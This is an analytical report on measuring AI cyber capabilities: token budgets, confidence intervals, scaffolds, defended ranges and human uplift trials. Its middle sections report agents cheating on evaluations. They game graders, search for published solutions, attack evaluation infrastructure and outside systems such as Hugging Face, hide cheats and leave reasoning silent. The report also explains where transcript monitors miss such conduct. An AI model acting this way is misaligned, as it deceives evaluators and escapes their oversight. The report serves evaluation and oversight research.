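AISI and Irregular found the same logarithmic pattern on shorter tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation ran part of its private test suite, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

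AISI's attempts were fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The expense comes from repeating them over many tasks. Irregular therefore suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 20 attempts has a cost per success of $200. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

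Evaluators don't need separate runs for every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, set one spending limit per run and then calculated the success rate at every lower limit. The agents were not told their budgets. An agent told that its money was running out might have worked differently, so the resulting curve describes agents that do not adjust their work to the remaining budget.

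A larger token budget does not always improve an agent's results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, reports that one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. A much larger budget made almost no difference to its success rate. An agent that hits its limit may have needed more tokens, or it may have been repeating steps without making progress. Larger budgets seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the scores of all six models that AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget.

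### The budget changes the measured rate of progress

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The tokens needed grew with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though the relationship is loose. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

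Time horizons also depend on the token budget. At the frontier, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes about 12 hours.

The larger budget also made the trend over time about 60% steeper for models released in the preceding year. A slope that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, but this conversion is only illustrative because AISI's 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. AISI keeps the small budget for its main series so that old and new models can be compared. The resulting trend is a reasonable measure of progress under a tight limit, but a poor guide to what a well-funded user could do.

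### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them equally among ten. On "The Last Ones", 10 million tokens per attempt would be too few for any model that AISI tested to finish.

On other tasks, dividing the budget helps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total token budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. Ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. On TerminalBench, they did better only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts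 than with one long one. The analysis didn't include cyber tasks, but hacking is more like TerminalBench than an exam, because an agent that starts again loses the access it has gained.

### What ten attempts can show

Even with the budget and the model fixed, repeated attempts turn out differently. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible success rates for such results. For an observed rate p in n attempts, the limits are

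(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With p = 0.6, it runs from about 31% to 83%. (The wider ranges quoted earlier for these results come from the exact Clopper-Pearson method.)

The two Wilson intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct test is better. Two equally capable agents would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% would take roughly 40 attempts with each agent.

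Many publications use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated results with known success rates and found it too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, an interval meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When every attempt fails, the simple interval has zero width, which rules out any success rate above 0%. The Wilson interval extends to 28% for 0 successes in 10 attempts and to 43% for 0 in 5. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the Clopper-Pearson method too conservative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small pass/fail samples.

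Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. AISI's expert-level scores appear to come from five attempts at each of 21 puzzles, which isn't equivalent to 105 independent tests because attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. Likewise, ten attempts at "The Last Ones" give some idea of how much an agent's results vary by chance on that network, but they don't show how its results would vary across networks.

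Rare successes take the most data to measure. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail every time in 90% of ten-attempt tests. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating runs early where the estimated success rate is already precise. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The tool requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important finding of a test.

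### Average steps, best runs and reliable success

An average number of steps can combine two very different kinds of run. Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of the difference between the models came from Mythos Preview's three complete runs.

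An agent's best single run shows how far it can get when things go well, but the best result tends to improve with more attempts. AISI gave some models ten attempts at 100 million tokens and others only five. If an agent finishes 20% of the time, the chance of at least one complete run is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten.

Two further measures take repetition into account. One is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other is pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Simply counting successes in one batch of k attempts would give a noisy result, so evaluators usually run more attempts and average over every possible group of k. For c successes in N attempts, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the estimate of pass@k as

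1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(N, k). Applied to the published completions of "The Last Ones", with k = 3, the two formulas give:

| Model | Completed attempts | At least one success in 3 | Success in all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 71% | 1% |
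| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |

These percentages are as uncertain as the counts behind them. For GPT-5.5, the Wilson limits of 11% and 60% give a range of 29% to 94% for the chance of at least one success in three attempts.

An attacker who can retry easily and without being noticed needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. K3's single completion matters for the same reason. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites it before concluding that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended company networks is no longer confined to a few closed models. One success is enough to support that conclusion for a network like AISI's, although the success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, retries are less useful and the success rate of the first attempt matters more.

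Someone who relies on an agent to do a job needs it to succeed every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi K3 in 57.4%. But Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks, and K3 for only 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its best results make it look far more dependable than it is.

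The average alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is. If every task had given Opus 5 the same 66.5% chance, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them. The actual figure is much higher because Opus 5 nearly always succeeds at some tasks and often fails at others. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a similar gap over three attempts. Scores were two to three times lower when all three had to succeed than when one was enough.

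### Checkpoints, scaffolds and feedback

Results can also shift between checkpoints of the same model. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better on both ranges, and AISI concluded that large jumps in capability don't always need a new release. Its data support a more modest version of that claim, because the change from 3 to 6 completions of "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. So could three completions of "Cooling Tower" in ten attempts, even if the earlier checkpoint had failed ten times. Both results point in the same direction, however, and evaluators certainly can't assume that a score for one checkpoint holds for another.

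The scaffold can matter more than the budget. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares the AgentXploit scaffold with OpenAI's Codex at finding and exploiting flaws in software for AI agents. Codex succeeded in 38.4% of tasks with its default budget and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. With a budget matched to AgentXploit's, Codex reached 46.3%, while AgentXploit, which divides the work between an analysing agent and an attacking agent, reached 59.3%. AgentXploit's developers ran the comparison themselves and had good reason to tune their own system carefully. A specialised scaffold also does not guarantee a better result, as PentestGPT-V2's failure on AgentCyberRange showed.

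Scaffolds also determine whether an agent can use a large budget, because a long run depends on the scaffold's summaries of earlier work. If a summary leaves out a password the agent found hours before, the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its hacking skill. AISI and Irregular acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how much of the gain from larger budgets comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

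Results also depend on what evaluators tell the agent between attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the researchers prompted the model to improve its answer or try a different approach after each answer that did not end the run. On Humanity's Last Exam, these extra attempts raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 when it received a neutral acknowledgement. The researchers' cyber data come from runs in which agents learned whether they had completed the task. This is realistic for attackers, who can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but the results would overstate how well an agent performs in a job where nobody checks its work.

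### Why a failure sets no upper limit

An agent that completes a task as intended has shown that it can do it, but a failure shows only that one combination of model, scaffold, prompt and budget did not succeed in the attempts made. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound on capability if the score is still rising when the test stops. Besides running out of budget, an agent might fail because its scaffold was inadequate, because it refused, or because it got stuck on something irrelevant, as the earlier Mythos Preview did in the office part of "Cooling Tower".

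Failures have to count as some evidence, because otherwise no test could support the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They are more informative when evaluators use large budgets, many attempts and several scaffolds, and when performance has stopped improving well before the limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops helping a model solve new tasks. Even then, the result applies only to the set-up tested, since performance could improve again with a different scaffold.

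### Conditions to look for beside a score

Readers often lack the information they need to judge a score. Of 61 sources that AISI's researchers reviewed for several benchmarks, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of independent attempts at each task. The table lists the main conditions, using the newer Mythos Preview's result on "The Last Ones" as an example.

| Condition | Example |
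|---|---|
| Model version | The newer of two checkpoints named Claude Mythos Preview |
| Task and starting point | 32 steps, with a foothold in the network and no active defenders |
| Scaffold | A simple reason-and-act loop that summarises earlier work |
| Feedback | The agent learns whether it has completed the task |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts and successes | 10 attempts, 6 complete |
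| Definition of success | All 32 steps in one attempt |
| Uncertainty | 31% to 83% (95% Wilson interval) |
| Trend at the budget limit | Nearly flat, based on five runs |

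## Whether a passing score was earned as intended

A passing score can mislead if the agent used a shortcut that the task did not allow, or if the task is broken so that nobody could pass it as designed. A pass on a broken task suggests that the agent found a way around it. Failing such a task is no evidence that the agent lacks skill.

### What evaluators count as cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to reach a goal by a route that the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". An attempt can count as cheating even if it fails or the model didn't intend to deceive anyone.

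CAISI uses a narrower definition, which Hamin and Edelman set out in November 2025. Under this definition, a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works, and solves the task in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended work, for instance by crashing a server it was supposed to break into.

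A model may also have learned the answer during training, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. This inflates the score too, but the agent does nothing forbidden during the run, and the transcript may look normal.

What counts as a shortcut depends on the rules of each test. An agent allowed to download tools from the internet, for example, can also find published solutions there. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend clear rules in the prompt and a common standard for what agents may use on each benchmark.

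### How often models cheat

AISI tested five models on its capture-the-flag tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. A language model reviewed the runs and marked those in which the agent cheated or tried to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

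The 475 runs would fit five attempts at each of the 95 tasks in AISI's suite in the spring, and the other four percentages also correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 475. If every model had that many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, though five models are too few to rule one out. AISI thinks training methods matter more.

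The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried several of these in a single run.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so it would be wrong to subtract 14.1% from GPT-5.4's score. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and knows of no successful cheating among them. This assurance depends on how well AISI can detect cheating.

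METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

CAISI's rates are much lower. It searched its old transcripts for runs that agents had solved by cheating.

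| Evaluator | Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Capture-the-flag tasks, five models | Runs with attempted cheating, out of all runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| METR | Tasks of more than eight hours, internal models | Runs with cheating, out of apparent successes | At least 16% |
| CAISI | Cybench (capture-the-flag) | Runs solved by cheating, out of all runs | At least 0.3% |
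| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Same | At least 0.1% by contamination and 0.2% by grader gaming |
| CAISI | Internal version of CVE-Bench (known flaws) | Same | At least 4.8% |

Part of the difference comes from how the rates are calculated. If agents pass 20 of 100 runs and cheat in three of those 20, they passed by cheating in 3% of all runs but 15% of successful runs. The models CAISI tested were also older, and the tasks were different.

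### How the score changes without the disqualified passes

Suppose an agent makes N runs and passes P of them, and reviewers disqualify D of the passes. An evaluator can report the result in three ways:

- count every pass: P / N
- treat disqualified passes as failures: (P − D) / N
- drop the disqualified runs from the data: (P − D) / (N − D)

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues report how many flags each model captured across 898 tasks (N = 898) and how many of those runs used the flaw that the task supplied. The difference between the two counts shows how often a model passed in another way.

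| Model | Flags captured | Accepted | Every pass counted | Disqualified passes as failures | Disqualified runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 25.2% | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 23.4% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 7.2% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the two leading models, differ by only 1.8 percentage points on flags. The gap grows to 4.1 points when disqualified passes count as failures, because GPT-5.5 loses 43% of its passes and Mythos Preview loses 31%.

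Many of these disqualified passes still took skill. Most often, the agent found a more powerful flaw near the one it had been given and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability, but use the lower figure as their main result because it allows a controlled comparison. Readers who want to know what an attacker could achieve may reasonably care more about the higher figure, although it also includes passes that relied on publicly known exploits.

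The lower figure depends on the AI judges. Claude made two errors in the check against human reviewers, both times accepting an attack that had used an unrelated flaw. The reviewers had rejected 28 runs in that sample, so Claude wrongly accepted about 7% of them. Claude alone judged Mythos Preview's runs. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 accepted successes should not count, and Mythos Preview would still be well ahead of GPT-5.5.

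The choice of how to score runs with cheating can matter far more for METR's time horizons. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

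The estimates differ widely because a horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and once METR dropped the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of those tasks. Treating cheating as failure avoids that problem but may understate the model's ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

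### Tasks with no valid solution

Some of the flaws in ExploitGym can probably only crash a program, so no agent could use them to run its own code. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the blogger abstatisticalconsulting estimates that only 60–70% of the tasks are solvable. On that estimate, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 25–29% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17.5% of all 898. This is one analyst's guess, but any impossible tasks do lower the reported rate, whereas invalid passes raise it.

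Other tasks become impossible by accident. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a configuration error made the task unsolvable. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI did not name the model.

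A task's prompt can also lead an agent to believe, wrongly, that it can solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI found this error in some of the 122 runs that it re-examined after agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

Researchers can measure cheating by giving agents tasks that can't be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests in coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. The researchers tell the agent to follow the specification, so they know that any pass is invalid without reading a transcript. *ImpossibleBench* reports cheating rates of 39% to 76% for five models from 2025. These rates can't be used to estimate how many passes on an ordinary test are invalid, because an agent can also pass an ordinary test honestly.

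### Do impossible tasks push agents out of scope?

Near-impossible tasks may push agents towards unintended solutions, because an agent keeps trying as long as its budget allows. If every permitted route fails, the only untried routes left are those that the evaluators did not intend. AISI sees good reason to think that such tasks lead models to more "creative" and more transgressive solutions.

The ExploitGym incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, fits this argument. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents came to suspect some tasks were impossible, which appears to have motivated them to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that reviewed the incident with METR, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. METR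 found a similar pattern on hard tasks across the four companies it studied, where agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete a task or appear to complete it.

Part of this pattern may arise because an agent that solves its task quickly stops before it has any reason to look for a shortcut. Fewer agents with easy tasks would then cheat, even if all agents were equally willing to.

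Other evidence suggests that broken tasks are not the only cause of cheating. In some of the runs AISI investigated, the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Models searched for walkthroughs and answers to Cybench tasks, even though CAISI had reference solutions for the benchmark. The five models in AISI's study cheated on a suite in which the best models can solve even the longest tasks.

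Impossible tasks therefore probably make out-of-scope actions more common, but fixing the tasks would not eliminate those actions. A better test would give the same agents solvable and unsolvable versions of each cyber task and compare what they do. None of the cyber results above comes from such a comparison. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route.

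### Checking scores against transcripts

Evaluators search transcripts to find invalid passes and broken tasks. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool it built with Meridian Labs to search thousands of transcripts in parallel. The searches use scanners, small programs that turn part of a transcript into a structured result, such as a yes or no. Some scanners look for refusals, and others look for calls to tools that the agent doesn't have. An example in AISI's documentation checks whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from completing its task.

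AISI recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building a scanner, to learn what the data look like and which signals to search for. Evaluators then compare a sample of the scanner's answers with human labels. If a question requires judgement, several people may need to label the same transcripts, because they may disagree.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system designed to find cheating. Three AI reviewers receive the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with an "other" category for anything new. Knowing the intended solution helps them recognise when the agent reached a correct answer in an unintended way. Each reviewer rates its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages so that a person can check them.

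CAISI reported only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. If a reviewer that notices nothing counts as zero, a case noticed by only one of the three reviewers can average at most about 3.3, even if that reviewer gives it the full 10. CAISI's rates would then exclude a subtle shortcut that only one reviewer noticed.

In October 2026 AISI introduced another open-source tool, Transect, for the people who read the transcripts. It helps them follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the original record.

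### What automated readers miss

AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had already identified. This test estimates how often the monitor misses familiar kinds of cheating, but not how often it misses kinds nobody has noticed yet. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts again for each new model, because a new model might find new ways to cheat.

AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. If the monitor caught 80% of the runs with cheating and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's detected rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 17.6%. The rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

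Testing whether a scan finds known cases is a useful check, but a weak one when few cases are known. Anthropic's scan of its old transcripts for signs of internet access found all four incidents the company already knew about. By the Wilson formula, four out of four is consistent with a detection rate as low as 51%.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal whether it cheated. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In one run, it questioned whether an action would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

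METR is more optimistic about monitoring models' written reasoning. It found that the most advanced models relied on this reasoning for hard tasks, which makes monitoring likely to work. The two findings are compatible, because a model may not need to plan a single shortcut but probably needs to plan a long and complicated scheme.

Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Therefore, the commands an agent ran and the results it received are better evidence than its own account.

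Agents may also try to hide their cheating. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI's agents were trying to learn how to conceal an earlier cheat from a check that was never going to happen. For now, AISI can often detect cheating by combining its monitor with manual review, but it warns that this process slows its work and that fast release schedules may not leave enough time for it.

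## How far test results carry over to defended networks and real attackers

An agent can earn its score as intended on a network that nobody is defending. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI added that its ranges also lack the defensive tools that real networks often have. The agent started with access to the network, so the test did not measure whether it could break in.

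A commenter in dgavey's Hacker News thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, quotes AISI's research paper on its ranges. AISI had installed Elastic Defend, which watches for intrusions, but had not set it to block them. AISI counted the alerts but left them out of the scores. Two agents that both reach step 20 therefore get the same score, even if a security team would have noticed one of them at step 3.

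Because of these gaps, AISI limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. Three complete runs are enough to support that conclusion, since they show that such an attack is possible, but AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it planned ranges with hardened systems, active monitoring and real-time incident response.

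### A hardened network without a security team

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows environments for the company's office, management and research systems. Administrators with the highest privileges use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection software.

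The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI had not planted a route for them to find, as it had in "The Last Ones". The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

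Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the Wilson formula, this result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 76% on this network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is therefore not typical of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

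Zero Energy is hardened, meaning its configuration makes an attack difficult. Its endpoint protection worked automatically, but neither people nor an AI system responded to incidents. Zorz lists other conditions that helped the agents. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so the outer layer of defence went largely untested.

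Some of the simplifications probably made the attack harder. Zero Energy has no real users for an attacker to deceive, and none of the old, half-forgotten and often vulnerable systems that build up in a working company. It also has no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. Leaving them out removes some defences and some ways in, so it could have made the attack easier or harder.

The December result extends AISI's April conclusion from weakly defended networks to a small, well-configured one, but not to a network where somebody notices the intruder and responds.

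### Defenders that react

AgentCyberRange, the public test from Fudan University, applies some of this pressure with antivirus software, decoys and simulated defenders. Some machines also restart periodically, so the agent loses access unless it has prepared a way back in. Agents recovered quickly when antivirus software removed their files, so Liu and colleagues conclude that simple blocking based on known patterns is often not enough against them.

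They also conclude that stealth remains an open problem for the agents. How much the agents' noise would help a real defender depends on whether anybody reads the logs in time. The headline scores combine ranges with and without defences, so they don't show how much the defences reduced the agents' success. The benchmark also leaves out attacks on Windows domains, which are the core of Zero Energy, so neither test can directly make up for what the other leaves out.

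In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put an AI defender in all 20 experiments. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender could use the network's monitoring tools and had a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten firewalls and review the configuration. The two agents then worked against each other for about five and a half hours.

The attacker compromised the simulated company network in all ten experiments, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. On a simulated military network, the defender won or held the attacker to a stalemate in all ten. The result did not depend on which of two models played the defender or which known hacking group the researchers told the attacker to imitate.

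The network itself may have contributed more to the ten military results than the defender did. In the group's earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over the military range completely, but only 4 hours for the company range. Balassone and colleagues argue that extra time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating their scans. But the experiment had no undefended runs under the same conditions, so it can't separate the defender's effect from the network's. The earlier work did compare defended and undefended runs, and AI defenders there reduced attackers' success by between 0 and 55%.

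Ten experiments on one network also can't show how company networks in general would fare. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies one of the defending models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The attacking model dates from February 2026 and is much weaker than the Astra models, but it still beat a live defender ten times out of ten on a network with an ordinary company layout. This is evidence against assuming that any active defence would have stopped the agents in AISI's tests.

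### Measuring help to people

All the tests so far measure what an agent achieves alone. A criminal with an AI model raises a different question, which is how much more that person can do with the model than without it. Researchers call the difference uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Measuring uplift requires human participants, including a control group that works without AI. The result depends on the participants as well as the model. A specialist who already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however capable the model is. A model that has never completed an attack alone may still help a beginner by explaining an error message.

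AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to run a randomised trial of this kind. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), had 157 participants, a mix of novices and technical participants who were all less skilled than expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, half worked with AI tools and half without. They attempted three complete attack chains, with tasks in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

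Completion rates for whole chains generally showed no statistically significant difference between people with and without AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

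AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally on every task. If so, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than the number who complete difficult ones.

A useful effect can be real even when the result isn't statistically significant. Suppose that novices made up half of the sample, with about 39 in each group, and that AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% margin of error on that 18-point gain would be about 20 points either way, so the data would be consistent with anything from no benefit to a gain of about 38 points. The harder chains are even less informative, because when almost everyone fails with or without AI, we can't tell from completion rates whether the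 models helped people get further.

Half of the trial participants with AI access also met refusals, and 40% of that half, about a fifth of everyone with access, needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial results are therefore closer to what an ordinary customer could do with a commercial product. AISI switches the safeguards off in its range tests, so those results are closer to what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model.

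The trial ended three months before Mythos Preview appeared, and none of the models named in it is nearly as capable as those that solved Zero Energy, so its modest results can't be applied to these stronger models. Once an agent can finish an attack alone, a novice may only have to start it, and could then succeed almost as often as the agent. The novice would need the same model without safeguards, a suitable scaffold, enough money and a connection to the target. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

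### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Real attackers need to find a flaw before they can exploit it. In a June 2026 review of Mythos Preview for Epoch AI, Ho explains why there is much better evidence of progress in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some sceptics had considered the two models equal. Ho attributes the disagreement partly to tests of an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

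Much of the jump in the index came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a set of cryptocurrency programs. These tests have no defenders who respond, so the index shares that limit. The jump is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploitation, but a seven-month advance on the index may not mean an equal advance against a company with a security team.

The evidence on finding flaws comes from real software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to help them secure their products. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But the programme also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The May figure is about 3.6 times the baseline, so if the organisations also spent 3.6 times as much on the search, they found no more flaws per dollar than before. Nobody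 has published the spending figures needed to check this.

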